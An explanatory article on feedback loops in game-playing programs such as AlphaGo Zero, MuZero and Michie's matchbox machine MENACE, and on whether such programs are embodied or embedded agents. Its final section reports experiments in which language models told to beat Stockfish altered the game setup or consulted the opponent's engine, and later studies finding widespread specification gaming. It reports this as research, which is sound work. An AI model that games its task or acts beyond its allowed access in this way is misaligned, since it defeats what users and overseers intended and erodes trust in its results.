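# Feedback loops in board-game programs and what makes such programs agents

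## How a program's moves come back to it as inputs

A board-game program is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or tic-tac-toe. In a match, the program's moves affect the positions it receives later. If it moves a knight, the opponent replies, and the next position it receives is the result of both moves. This doesn't happen when a chess editor gives the program a set of unrelated puzzles, each a single position with a best move to find. Puzzle 13 is the same whatever the program answered for puzzle 12.

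A system is in a *feedback loop* when its outputs change the inputs it receives later. In a game, an error on move 12 leaves the program with a worse position on move 13 and probably on every move after that, whereas an error in a series of separate puzzles affects only the puzzle where it occurs. A strong move can also lead to positions the program would never have received otherwise. The usual textbook account of an *agent*, a thing that acts, starts from this loop.

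### Player, environment and policy

*Agents and Environments*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent as something that acts in an environment. The agent receives stimuli from the environment and performs actions that can affect it. A controller inside the agent turns the stimuli received so far into the next command. Describing board games takes only a few terms from this account.

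The *state* of a game is everything about the present moment that affects how the game can continue. In chess, it includes the arrangement of the pieces, whether each side may still castle, how often the position has occurred before, and how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move. The last two matter because either can lead to a draw. An *observation* is what the player receives at its turn, which may be the whole state or only part of it. An *action* is a move. The player's *history* at a given turn is all its observations so far, including the present one, and all its own earlier actions. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a player has observed so far to its next move, or to probabilities over moves.

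The *environment* is everything that turns the player's moves into its next observations. A game produces a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃ and so on, where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The policy computes each action from the history before it, and the environment computes each new observation from what has happened so far, including the latest action.

It may seem odd to file a human opponent under "environment", next to the rules and the board. The reason is that the rules alone do not determine what the program receives next. Suppose the program, playing White, opens by advancing its king's pawn two squares. The rules then give a position in which Black is to move, and the program has nothing to do in that position. Its next decision comes only after Black's reply. If this particular opponent answers with the king's pawn 60% of the time and with the queen's bishop's pawn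 40% of the time, then for the program the opening move leads to one position with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4, much as if the board rolled a die. In general, if the program's move a turns state s into an intermediate position s′, and the opponent plays reply b there with probability σ(b | s′), the probability that the program next receives state s″ is

P(s″ | s, a) = the sum of σ(b | s′) over all replies b that turn s′ into s″.

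The formula for the environment includes the opponent's policy σ, so changing the opponent changes the environment even though the rules of chess stay the same. If the opponent learns from game to game, the program's environment also changes from game to game. The division between player and environment depends on the point of view, because the program is also part of the opponent's environment.

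### Fixed lists and responsive play

A player's moves can change its later inputs without the player using them. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show this completely. In this example, the squares are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, so 5 is the centre and 1, 3, 7 and 9 are the corners. The program plays X and moves first. Its whole strategy is to take squares in the order 5, 1, 9, 2, 8, skipping any that are already filled.

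The program, X, takes 5, and its opponent, O, takes 3. X takes 1, which threatens to complete the diagonal 1-5-9, and O blocks at 9. The next entry on the program's list is 9, which is taken, so the program skips it and plays 2. O already holds 3 and 9, so it plays 6 and wins with the right-hand column.

The program could instead use a policy that consults the board. This policy completes a line if it can. If it can't, it blocks any line that O could complete on the next move, and if there is none, it follows the same list. The first four marks are the same as before. At its third move the program cannot complete a line, but O threatens 3-6-9, so the policy returns 6. That move also threatens 4-5-6, so O has to block at 4. The program then plays 2 from the list, O blocks the middle column at 8, and X fills the last square, 7. The game is a draw.

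Engineers call the list player *open loop* because it carries out a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens, and the responsive player *closed loop* because it acts in response to the results of its earlier actions. The list player's instruction to skip filled squares is a small piece of closed-loop behaviour. Without it, an opponent who knew the list could make any list fail by occupying the second square on it. A controller that follows a fixed sequence needs very little memory. *Agents and Environments* notes that a program counter, which records the current place in the sequence, can be enough.

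In both games X's marks changed the positions that came back to it, so both had a feedback loop, but only the responsive policy used it. Whether using the loop helps depends on the environment. Against an opponent who always takes the lowest-numbered free square, the list 5, 3, 7 wins every time, because O takes 1 and 2 while X completes the diagonal. No responsive policy can do better. Responding helps when the player cannot predict what its moves will lead to, which is usually the case against a capable opponent.

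### What AlphaGo Zero's network receives and returns

Go is a game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of expert human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. It started from random play and learned by playing against itself. Soon afterwards, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go under the name AlphaZero.

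At the centre of both programs is a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes a position s and returns two things at once:

(p, v) = f(s).

The vector p gives a probability for each possible move. In Go it has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The number v is an evaluation of the position for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

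The input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19 and filled with zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, another eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one records which colour is to move. The input includes past positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal. For chess, AlphaZero's input has 119 grids, with 14 for each of eight positions and seven for information such as castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

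A stone that AlphaGo Zero places is in the network's input at the program's next turn. For its next three turns, the input also shows when the stone was placed, because it still includes the last position without the stone.

The network can play on its own by picking the move with the highest probability in p. DeepMind tested this, and the result helps to distinguish what each part of the system contributes. The complete program does more than consult the network once before it moves.

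### How the search chooses among moves

Before each real move, AlphaGo Zero runs a *Monte-Carlo tree search*, a procedure that explores possible continuations and concentrates on those that look promising. The search builds a tree whose root is the current board position. Each branch is a move, and each further node is the position that move would produce. For every branch, the program stores four numbers: the prior probability P that the network gave the move, the number of times N that the search has taken the branch, the total W of the evaluations found below it, and their mean Q = W/N.

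One simulation goes as follows. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the branch with the highest value of Q + U, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once and returns move probabilities and a value. The program adds the position to the tree, stores the probabilities on its outgoing branches, and then goes back up the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q with the new value. Then the next simulation begins at the root. The term U comes from a rule that the literature calls PUCT:

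U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum under the root runs over all moves b available in position s, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried. U is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so in the long run the choice of move depends mainly on Q.

In an invented example with three legal moves, c = 1 and the search has run 16 simulations through the root, so the square root is 4.

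| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 × 4 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.50 |

The search goes down branch C, although C has the lowest mean value of the three, because one visit is little evidence of a branch's value. Suppose the new position it reaches is bad for the program, with a value of −0.30. C then has two visits and a mean of (0.10 − 0.30)/2 = −0.10. Its U falls to 0.27 and its total to 0.17. A's total is now 0.49, so the next simulation goes down A. The network's output for one imagined position has changed which imagined position it receives next.

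At nodes where it is the opponent's turn, AlphaGo Zero's search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it considers the replies that the program itself would favour if it were playing that side. The program has no separate model of its opponent.

When the simulations are over, the program picks its real move from the visit counts. The probability of playing move a is

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ),

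where τ, the temperature, controls how much randomness remains. With the 17 visits of the example (10, 5 and 2) and τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. With τ = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.19 and 0.03, and as τ approaches zero the program plays A with certainty. DeepMind used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, for the sake of variety, and a temperature near zero for the rest. In evaluation matches AlphaZero simply played the move with the most visits.

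When the opponent actually replies, the program keeps the part of the tree below the moves the two players made, along with its statistics, and discards the rest. The opponent's choice therefore determines which of the program's earlier calculations are kept.

The search adds a great deal of playing strength. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. The complete AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Its raw network, which played its most probable move with no lookahead, reached 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The complete program and the raw network received the same kind of input and both responded to the board, so the gap of more than 2,000 points comes from the search between receiving a position and choosing a move.

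### Self-play and the training loss

The parameters θ start out random, and at that stage the network's probabilities and values are worthless. Training improves them through self-play, in which the program chooses the moves for both sides, with a full search at each turn. When a game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw). For every position in the game the system stores a triple: the position, the search probabilities π, and the result z for the player whose turn it was. A separate process draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

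l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The last, with a small constant k, keeps the parameters from growing large. (The papers write c for this constant too, though it has nothing to do with the one in the search rule.)

In the earlier example position, the network gave p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the search gave π = (0.59, 0.29, 0.12). If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is about 0.951, and it would fall to about 0.925 if p matched π exactly. A training step nudges v upwards and shifts probability from move C to move A, because the search gave C less probability than the network did and A more.

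Over millions of positions, the network learns to match the search probabilities, which usually favor stronger moves than the network's initial move probabilities. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and that search supplies better training targets. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "policy improvement operator", and the whole method as a repeated alternation between improving a policy and evaluating it.

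In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, with 800 simulations per move, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the previous year, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, which gives some idea of how narrowly the network's guesses focused its search.

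The program learns from games it plays against itself, so a move it never tries produces no data. To give every legal move some chance of a visit, the designers added random noise during self-play, which makes up a quarter of the prior probability at the root. The noise does not remove every weakness of self-play, some of which appear only against opponents unlike the program.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in how quickly training changes the player that generates the games. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with the latest parameters. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program adjusts its policy according to the rewards its actions bring), calls it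 surprising that one architecture mastered games as different as chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero used the same method for all three, changing only the rules, the encoding of the board and moves, and a little scaling.

### Three loops on three timescales

In this account, a program's outputs come back to it as inputs through three loops. In the *move loop*, the program's move changes the board, and the program uses the changed board to choose its next move in the same game. In the *search loop*, the program simulates an exchange of moves before it chooses one real move. In the *training loop*, a network is adjusted on games that earlier versions of it played.

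| Loop | What comes back | Over what time | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move loop | The position after the program's move and the opponent's reply | One game, turn by turn | The rules and, normally, the parameters θ |
| Search loop | Values of imagined positions, which alter the counts and means that steer the next simulation | One turn: about 0.4 seconds for AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations | The real board and θ |
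| Training loop | Search probabilities and results of finished games, which alter θ | Many games: about three days in AlphaGo Zero's first run | The rules, the layout of the network, the search procedure and the form of the loss |

The three loops are nested: each pass of the training loop includes many complete games, each game consists of many passes of the move loop, and the program runs the search loop hundreds of times on each of its turns. Only the move loop passes through anything outside the program. The search loop uses a simulator of the rules in place of the board and the program's own network in place of the opponent. During self-play, the opponent in the actual game is also the same program.

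The feedback loops one finds depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only the network, the search tree is outside it, and there is feedback across the boundary because the network's outputs affect which position it receives next. This exchange is internal computation if the system is the whole program, and the opponent cannot see it, just as they cannot see a human player's thoughts.

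In a match the network is normally a *frozen network*, meaning its parameters do not change while it plays. Freezing stops the training loop but leaves the other two running. A frozen network can still contribute to highly responsive play because the position it receives changes each turn, but it cannot learn from the match. It returns the same probabilities and value for the same input in every game. The program can carry information from one turn to the next only through the board, the recent positions in the input, or the retained part of the search tree, and none of these survives the end of the game. Even if an opponent finds a trick that beats the program, the next game starts from the same parameters.

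### MuZero and a learned substitute for the rules

AlphaGo Zero's search relies on an exact simulator, which applies the rules of Go to work out what would happen after a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's later program MuZero replaces this simulator with a three-part network. A representation function turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

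The learned model replaces the rules in three places inside the search. First, it supplies the position that follows each move. Second, the search needs no list of legal moves below the root, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. At the root, where the real game can supply the list, the program still excludes illegal moves. Third, the search may continue past the end of an imagined game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

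The training doesn't require a hidden state to look like a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the model by unrolling it five moves ahead along MuZero's own recorded games and comparing its predicted probabilities, values and rewards with what the searches and games had produced. The hidden state may leave out anything about the position that these predictions don't need. The input still has to contain enough information to make the predictions possible, so for chess the designers lengthened the record of past positions from 8 to 100 to let the network predict draws correctly.

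MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and, with a smaller network, slightly outperformed it in Go. DeepMind trained MuZero's learned model of Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with up to 10 seconds per move, MuZero still played as well as a program that used the true rules. In the 57 Atari video games on which DeepMind also tested MuZero, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learned model was less accurate there.

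An imagined sequence can drift away from what would really happen, because each predicted state builds on the prediction before it. The move loop limits this drift because the program discards its predicted state after every real move and encodes the actual observation. Errors in the model can therefore spoil one turn's search, but they don't carry over into the next turn's starting point. If someone cut MuZero off from the board and had it play on from its predictions alone, it would be playing open loop, however elaborate its search.

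### A training loop made of matchboxes

A training loop can run without a neural network or a computer. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play tic-tac-toe. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes its rules in full, and anyone can inspect every part of the loop.

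MENACE always moves first. Each box stands for one position that the first player can face, with rotations and mirror images counted as the same position. Michie gives the number of boxes as 287, while *MENACE* (2015), a web page by someone who programmed a playable version, gives 304. Inside each box are beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. To get the machine's move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward so that a V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead. The operator plays the move of that colour, the opponent replies, and the operator looks for the box that matches the new position. This is a complete move loop in which the operator transfers MENACE's moves to the board and uses the resulting positions to select the next box.

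The machine learns only through the changes the operator makes to its beads after each game. The operator goes back to the three or four boxes that the machine used. After a loss, the operator removes the selected bead from each box. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the selected colour to each box, and after a win, three.

MENACE's box for the empty board starts with four beads of each of three colours, which stand for a corner, a side and the centre. Every other opening is equivalent to one of these by symmetry, so the probability of opening in the centre is 4/12, or 33%. If MENACE opens there and loses, the probability drops to 3/11, or 27%. A draw raises it to 5/13, about 38%, and a win to 7/15, about 47%.

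Later boxes start with fewer beads of each colour: three at the machine's second move, two at its third and one at its fourth. If a box for the fourth move has three free squares and one bead for each, a single loss removes the only bead for the move just played, and the machine never makes that move in that position again. A win raises the move's probability from 1/3 to 4/6. Michie wanted the same bonus or forfeit to change late moves more because they are probably more responsible for the result than early ones. In contrast, AlphaGo Zero's value targets give every position in a game the same final result, with only the sign depending on whose turn it was.

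Michie also had the method programmed, with some changes, on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about one game per second. The program stored odds instead of beads. For example, suppose a move had a probability of 2/5 (odds of 2 to 3) and the multiplier for that stage was 2. If the move led to a win, the odds became 4 to 3 and the probability 4/7. Both sides could also learn at once, and after a few hundred games both were playing at a near-expert level. Each side's opponent therefore improved along with it, as AlphaGo Zero's did more than fifty years later. But Nought and Cross learned separately, whereas AlphaGo Zero has one network for both colours.

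Learning against random opponents went less well, and neither of two trial runs with Nought as the learner reached faultless play. Michie blamed reinforcements that were too strong, so that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions" and never fully unlearned them. Any training loop carries this risk, because early results change the policy, which determines which results come later. If a sound move loses its last bead through bad luck, the machine never plays it again and so cannot correct the mistake. Michie's next version compared each result with the recent average, so a draw strengthened a move if recent games had mostly been losses and weakened it if they had mostly been wins.

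Unlike AlphaGo Zero, MENACE has no search loop, so it never tries out a move before making it. Its boxes are also independent, so learning in one position does not affect its play in any other. That works for a few hundred positions, and Michie limited the method to problems with few enough choice-points to list. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, which is too many for any collection of boxes to cover. A neural network avoids this problem because an adjustment made for one position also changes its output for similar ones.

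The matchboxes also show that a program can easily have one loop without another. If the operator stops adding and removing beads, MENACE still chooses its moves according to what is on the board, but its policy no longer changes, like that of a trained network in a match. It then has only a move loop, as AlphaGo Zero's raw network does. A chess program working through a stack of puzzles, by contrast, has no move loop. It may search millions of continuations for each puzzle, but its answers don't affect which position it gets next.

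*Agents and Environments* would probably count all of these as agents. It lists a person, a worm, a corporation and a lamp as examples of things that act in an environment, and it allows controllers that only step through a fixed sequence, so the list 5, 1, 9, 2, 8 would count too. Anyone who wants the word to distinguish a Go champion from a lamp needs a narrower test. The test could be whether the program interacts with a board and an opponent, whether it weighs moves before making one, or whether it has changed in response to results, which a frozen network stops doing before the match begins. Which of these loops, if any, makes the program an agent?

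## Embodied players and embedded players

One answer to that question is that no feedback loop is enough, because an agent needs a body and a board-game program has none. Another is that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, while a game program acts on its game from outside. A player with a body is usually called *embodied*, and a player that is part of the world it acts on is called *embedded*. The two properties are easy to confuse, but a player can have either without the other.

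A player is embodied when it acts and senses through a physical or simulated body, so that its movement changes what it senses. For example, when a chess robot with a camera on its arm reaches for a knight, the camera's view of the board shifts before the opponent has done anything. AlphaZero has no body, and its input changes only when the position on the board changes.

A player is embedded when it is a physical part of the world it acts on, with no guaranteed separation between its workings and that world. The computer that runs AlphaZero draws electricity, warms the room and stops if somebody unplugs it. The same is true of any running program, so all of them are in fact embedded. Designers can still describe a program as if it were outside its world, often with good reason, so the table has separate columns for the facts and for the designers' description.

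| Player | Embodied? | Embedded in the designers' description? | Embedded in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero in a match | No | No: positions come in and moves go out | Yes |
| A program that steers a simulated animal with legs and eyes | Yes, in a simulated body | No: nothing in the simulated world can touch the program | Yes |
| A program that manages a data centre, including the computer it runs on | No | Yes | Yes |
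| A chess robot whose designers allow for its motors wearing out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The argument that an agent needs a body

*An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025), a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, makes a detailed case for bodies, starting with definitions. To *be* a body, a thing that thinks must be a connected piece of matter. To *have* a body, it must also be able to sense the external world. To be *embodied*, it must also directly control the movement of some objects in that world. Someone who could see and hear but could not move at all, not even their eyes, would have a body without being embodied. The parts that sense and move need not be attached to the part that thinks, so a device that controls lamps from across the house could count as embodied if it could also sense.

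Agency, for Miller, is the capacity to act intentionally, with an expectation of the outcome, and to compare that expectation with what happens. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An agent can act intentionally.
2. An intentional act is a bodily movement that an intention causes and whose results the agent expects.
3. Making such a movement takes a body that one can control.
4. Expecting certain sensations takes an ability to sense.
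5. An agent therefore has a body that it can control and sense with, so it is embodied.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Miller goes on to weaken. A brain in a vat could exchange signals with a computer that simulates a whole world for it. The brain's intentions and expectations could be exactly like those of a person walking about, and the simulated world could still prove its expectations wrong. Miller accepts that this brain might be an agent, although it controls nothing in the physical world. (Miller uses "embodied" only for physical bodies, which is narrower than the use in the table.) In a vivid dream, by contrast, the dreamer's own brain produces both the act and its result, so nothing from outside can contradict the expectation. Miller concludes that agency requires only "a sense of embodiment", and that a simulated world is enough if something other than the agent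 generates it.

That concession matters a lot for chess programs, because a move channel already connects the program to something outside it. If the program's search gives most of its visits to a reply with the king's pawn, but the opponent plays the queen's bishop's pawn, the opponent's choice makes the next position different from the one the search favoured. Miller allows that something can be an agent over a limited world, such as a simple game, though its level of agency is then limited too.

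A defender of embodiment could answer that a body also teaches an organism which changes it caused itself. Miller draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of how this works. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, a duplicate called an *efference copy* goes to the sensory systems. The organism can then predict the sensation that its own movement will cause and attribute any other sensation to the outside world. This is why people aren't startled when they turn their heads and feel their hair brush their necks. A chess program, however, can make the same distinction without a body, because the rules let it compute the position that its own move produces, and the opponent causes any further change.

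Miller sometimes makes the stronger claim that an agent must believe it is embodied. The vat and dream examples show at most that an agent needs something outside it that can contradict its expectations, and a player could have this without any belief about a body. The point about dreams also only partly applies to programs, because each simulation in AlphaGo Zero's search can correct an earlier estimate of a move, even though the search is purely internal. The search cannot correct a mistake about how a particular opponent plays, because the program's own network guides both sides of the imagined game.

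The lack of a body is therefore a weak reason to deny that a chess program is an agent. A sceptic would do better to challenge premise 1, because it is far from obvious that a search which follows the highest value of Q + U has intentions.

### Alexei and Emmy

Embeddedness causes difficulties of another kind, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of presses would produce. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

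Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, and her brain and her decisions are part of it. She therefore has no separate function to feed inputs into.

A mathematical counterpart to Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, rules out those that conflict with its observations so far, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. An environment whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so one with a program 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can carry out AIXI's own calculation in full, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and point out that most of the leading theories of rational agency also assume that the agent is separate from its environment.

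Emmy has four problems that Alexei doesn't:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output. The world may contain copies of her, or accurate predictions of her, and it is unclear what "the result of choosing differently" would mean when her choice is one more fact about the world.
- She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and the truth is not among the hypotheses she can consider in full.
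- She can reason about herself and change herself, so she needs some assurance that the changed Emmy will still pursue her goals.
- She consists of parts, like everything around her, and a part that she sets to work on a subgoal may end up working against the whole.

The difficulty about choosing is the least intuitive of these. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose the agent understands its own workings so well that it is certain it will take the $5. To find out what the $10 would bring, it calculates the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10:

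P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0.

The calculation has no answer. An agent that works by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, and takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 yields more. If it finds a proof of the statement "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0", it takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Löb's theorem, a result about what a logical system can prove about its own proofs, implies that the agent will find such a proof if it searches for long enough.

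AlphaZero doesn't have this problem. Its search uses the rules to work out the position after each legal move, as Alexei would, and never conditions on a prediction of which move AlphaZero will choose.

### Which of Emmy's problems a chess program meets

In a timed game, thinking changes the situation because it uses up the player's clock. Suppose a program runs 4,000 simulations per second, as AlphaGo Zero did, and has 60 seconds left for its next 40 moves. An even split gives it 1.5 seconds, or 6,000 simulations, per move. If it spends 20 seconds on one difficult position, it has 40 seconds for the other 39 moves, or about 4,100 simulations each. The program's computation therefore affects the rest of the game through the clock as well as through the move it sends.

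Designers can mostly remove this difficulty by adding the remaining time to the program's input or by fixing the amount of search in advance, as DeepMind did in AlphaZero's training. The clock then becomes one more feature of the game, and Alexei's description fits again. A small part of Emmy's problem remains if the program calculates how best to divide its time, since that calculation also takes time.

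The limit on the size of a world model affects chess programs more seriously. A program can hold an exact model of the rules of chess but not all their consequences, because there are far too many possible positions. It therefore has no way to work out, in any practical amount of time, whether White can force a win from the opening position. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called *logical uncertainty*. Alexei has none of it, whereas AlphaZero's value v is a guess, needed only because the program cannot compute far enough ahead.

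The environment also includes the opponent, who may be at least as complicated as the program. To predict a copy of itself exactly, AlphaGo Zero would need to run another complete search of 1,600 simulations at each of the 1,600 positions its own search visits. That comes to 2.56 million simulations, which would take nearly 11 minutes for a move that now takes 0.4 seconds. Even then, the prediction would fail if the real copy had switched to the same longer method.

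A chess program in self-play loses nothing by treating its copy like any other opponent, even though playing against itself looks like the clearest case of an Emmy problem. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots that run the same code, and have had the same experiences, should act as if its decision controlled both. The answer matters in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where each of two copies gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays. It matters very little in chess. The two sides never choose from the same position, because whose turn it is forms part of the position. And since one side's +1 is the other side's −1, no pair of decisions could leave both copies better off. The copies do affect each other through training, where an adjustment to θ that improves White's play also changes Black's.

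A program with a frozen network does not modify itself by making moves in a match. In training, the program's moves do become data that change the network's parameters, but the search chooses moves for their value in the current game, regardless of what the network will learn from them. Part of the search works against the program as a whole by looking for the simulated opponent's best replies, but this does no harm because it can only affect the counts and mean values in the search tree.

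### The agent model and the fixed policy

The division into player and environment, with observations passing one way and actions the other, is often called the *agent model*. It is a simplified way of looking at a system, and no physical boundary in the computer corresponds to it. Engineers can use the model to build a program without including the model in the program. AlphaZero, for example, has no representation of itself as an agent facing an environment, just as a house insulated using thermodynamics contains no theory of heat.

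The frame works well when what it leaves out makes little difference. It suits an Atari game because nothing on the screen can alter the program playing it. A robot vacuum cleaner is on the same floor it cleans, but its designers can still work out much of its behavior by considering only bumps as inputs and wheel movements as outputs.

The model usually treats the environment as changing and the player's policy as fixed, and much of the theory built on it depends on this assumption. A frozen network satisfies it during a match. Whether MENACE, the matchbox machine, satisfies it depends on what one calls the policy. If the policy is the contents of the boxes, it changes after every game. But one could also count the operator's rule for adding and removing beads as part of the policy. The policy then maps the record of all games so far to the next move, and the odds of a centre opening shift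 because the record changes, while the policy stays fixed.

This repair works only while the rule stays fixed, and Michie later changed the rule. An observer could widen the boundary again to include Michie, but if every part of the player can change, the theory has no fixed policy to describe. Where to stop widening the boundary is one of the choices that make up an observer's *reference frame*.

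The model also omits the machinery. It treats a program as a function from observations to actions, but real computers take time, make errors and wear out. Engineers who think only in these terms may neglect the sensors and motors. They may also assume that people must hand over control permanently when they switch a system on, and so overlook designs that people could keep correcting. A machine that applied the model to itself would make similar mistakes. If a worn motor made its arm move late, the machine could attribute the delay only to the environment. If an engineer adjusted its parameters, its self-model could not represent the change.

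### Language models with more than the board in reach

A language model, a network that produces text, can play a board game by writing its moves. The surrounding software determines what else the text can affect. In the tic-tac-toe experiments in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the software extracts one of nine actions from the model's answer, one for each square. That action affects the next board the model receives, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nothing else it writes affects the game. Like Alexei, the model has a closed move loop and fixed channels.

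*Winning at All Cost* (2025) has no feedback loop. Its prompt describes a tic-tac-toe program and a position in which the model, playing X, will almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent. It also lists possible actions, some of which go beyond making a legal move. The model answers once, and its answer has no effect because there is no actual game. The experiment measures what a model writes about such a choice, which may differ from what it does when its actions have effects.

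Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had language models play a real game, chess, through a much wider channel. It told the models to beat Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the models played Black and entered their moves through a computer's command line, so they could also affect other things on the computer. The researchers could read the scratchpad where each model wrote out its reasoning. They expected that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning would be more likely than earlier ones to get around obstacles in ways people would not want.

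The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between January 10 and February 13, 2025. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to get around the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. None of the other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) tried without hints from the researchers. In some trials, a model changed the game's setting instead of playing on. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

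Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade Research's director, told TIME that the figures are approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. The researchers had seen higher rates for o1-preview in preliminary tests but left those results out when the rates later fell. Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect.

It is debatable whether this behaviour counts as cheating. A programmer who edits a game to test an engine isn't cheating, and a model with broad access to a computer and an instruction to win might reasonably interpret the task as a puzzle about the computer. But everyone knows what playing chess involves, and most of the models given the same task simply played. This dispute doesn't affect the question of embeddedness, because the models' actions reached beyond the board either way.

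A small follow-up from September 2026, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as White against Stockfish. In 3 of 10 games, the model used the opponent's engine to help choose its moves. The experimenter then added 95 words about honesty and integrity to the start of the prompt, without mentioning engines. The model didn't use the engine in any of the next 10 games, and it lost them all. This is weak evidence that the wording helped, because if it had no effect, all three games with engine use would still fall in the first ten by chance about one time in ten.

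In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe the earlier chess and tic-tac-toe experiments as single toy settings. They test models in eight settings for *specification gaming*, actions that score well but that developers or users did not intend. Every leading model they tested did this in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by between 32% and 170%, which fits Palisade's expectation. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that all five models it had tested went outside the bounds of their tasks, and that stronger models were no more likely to do so than weaker ones.

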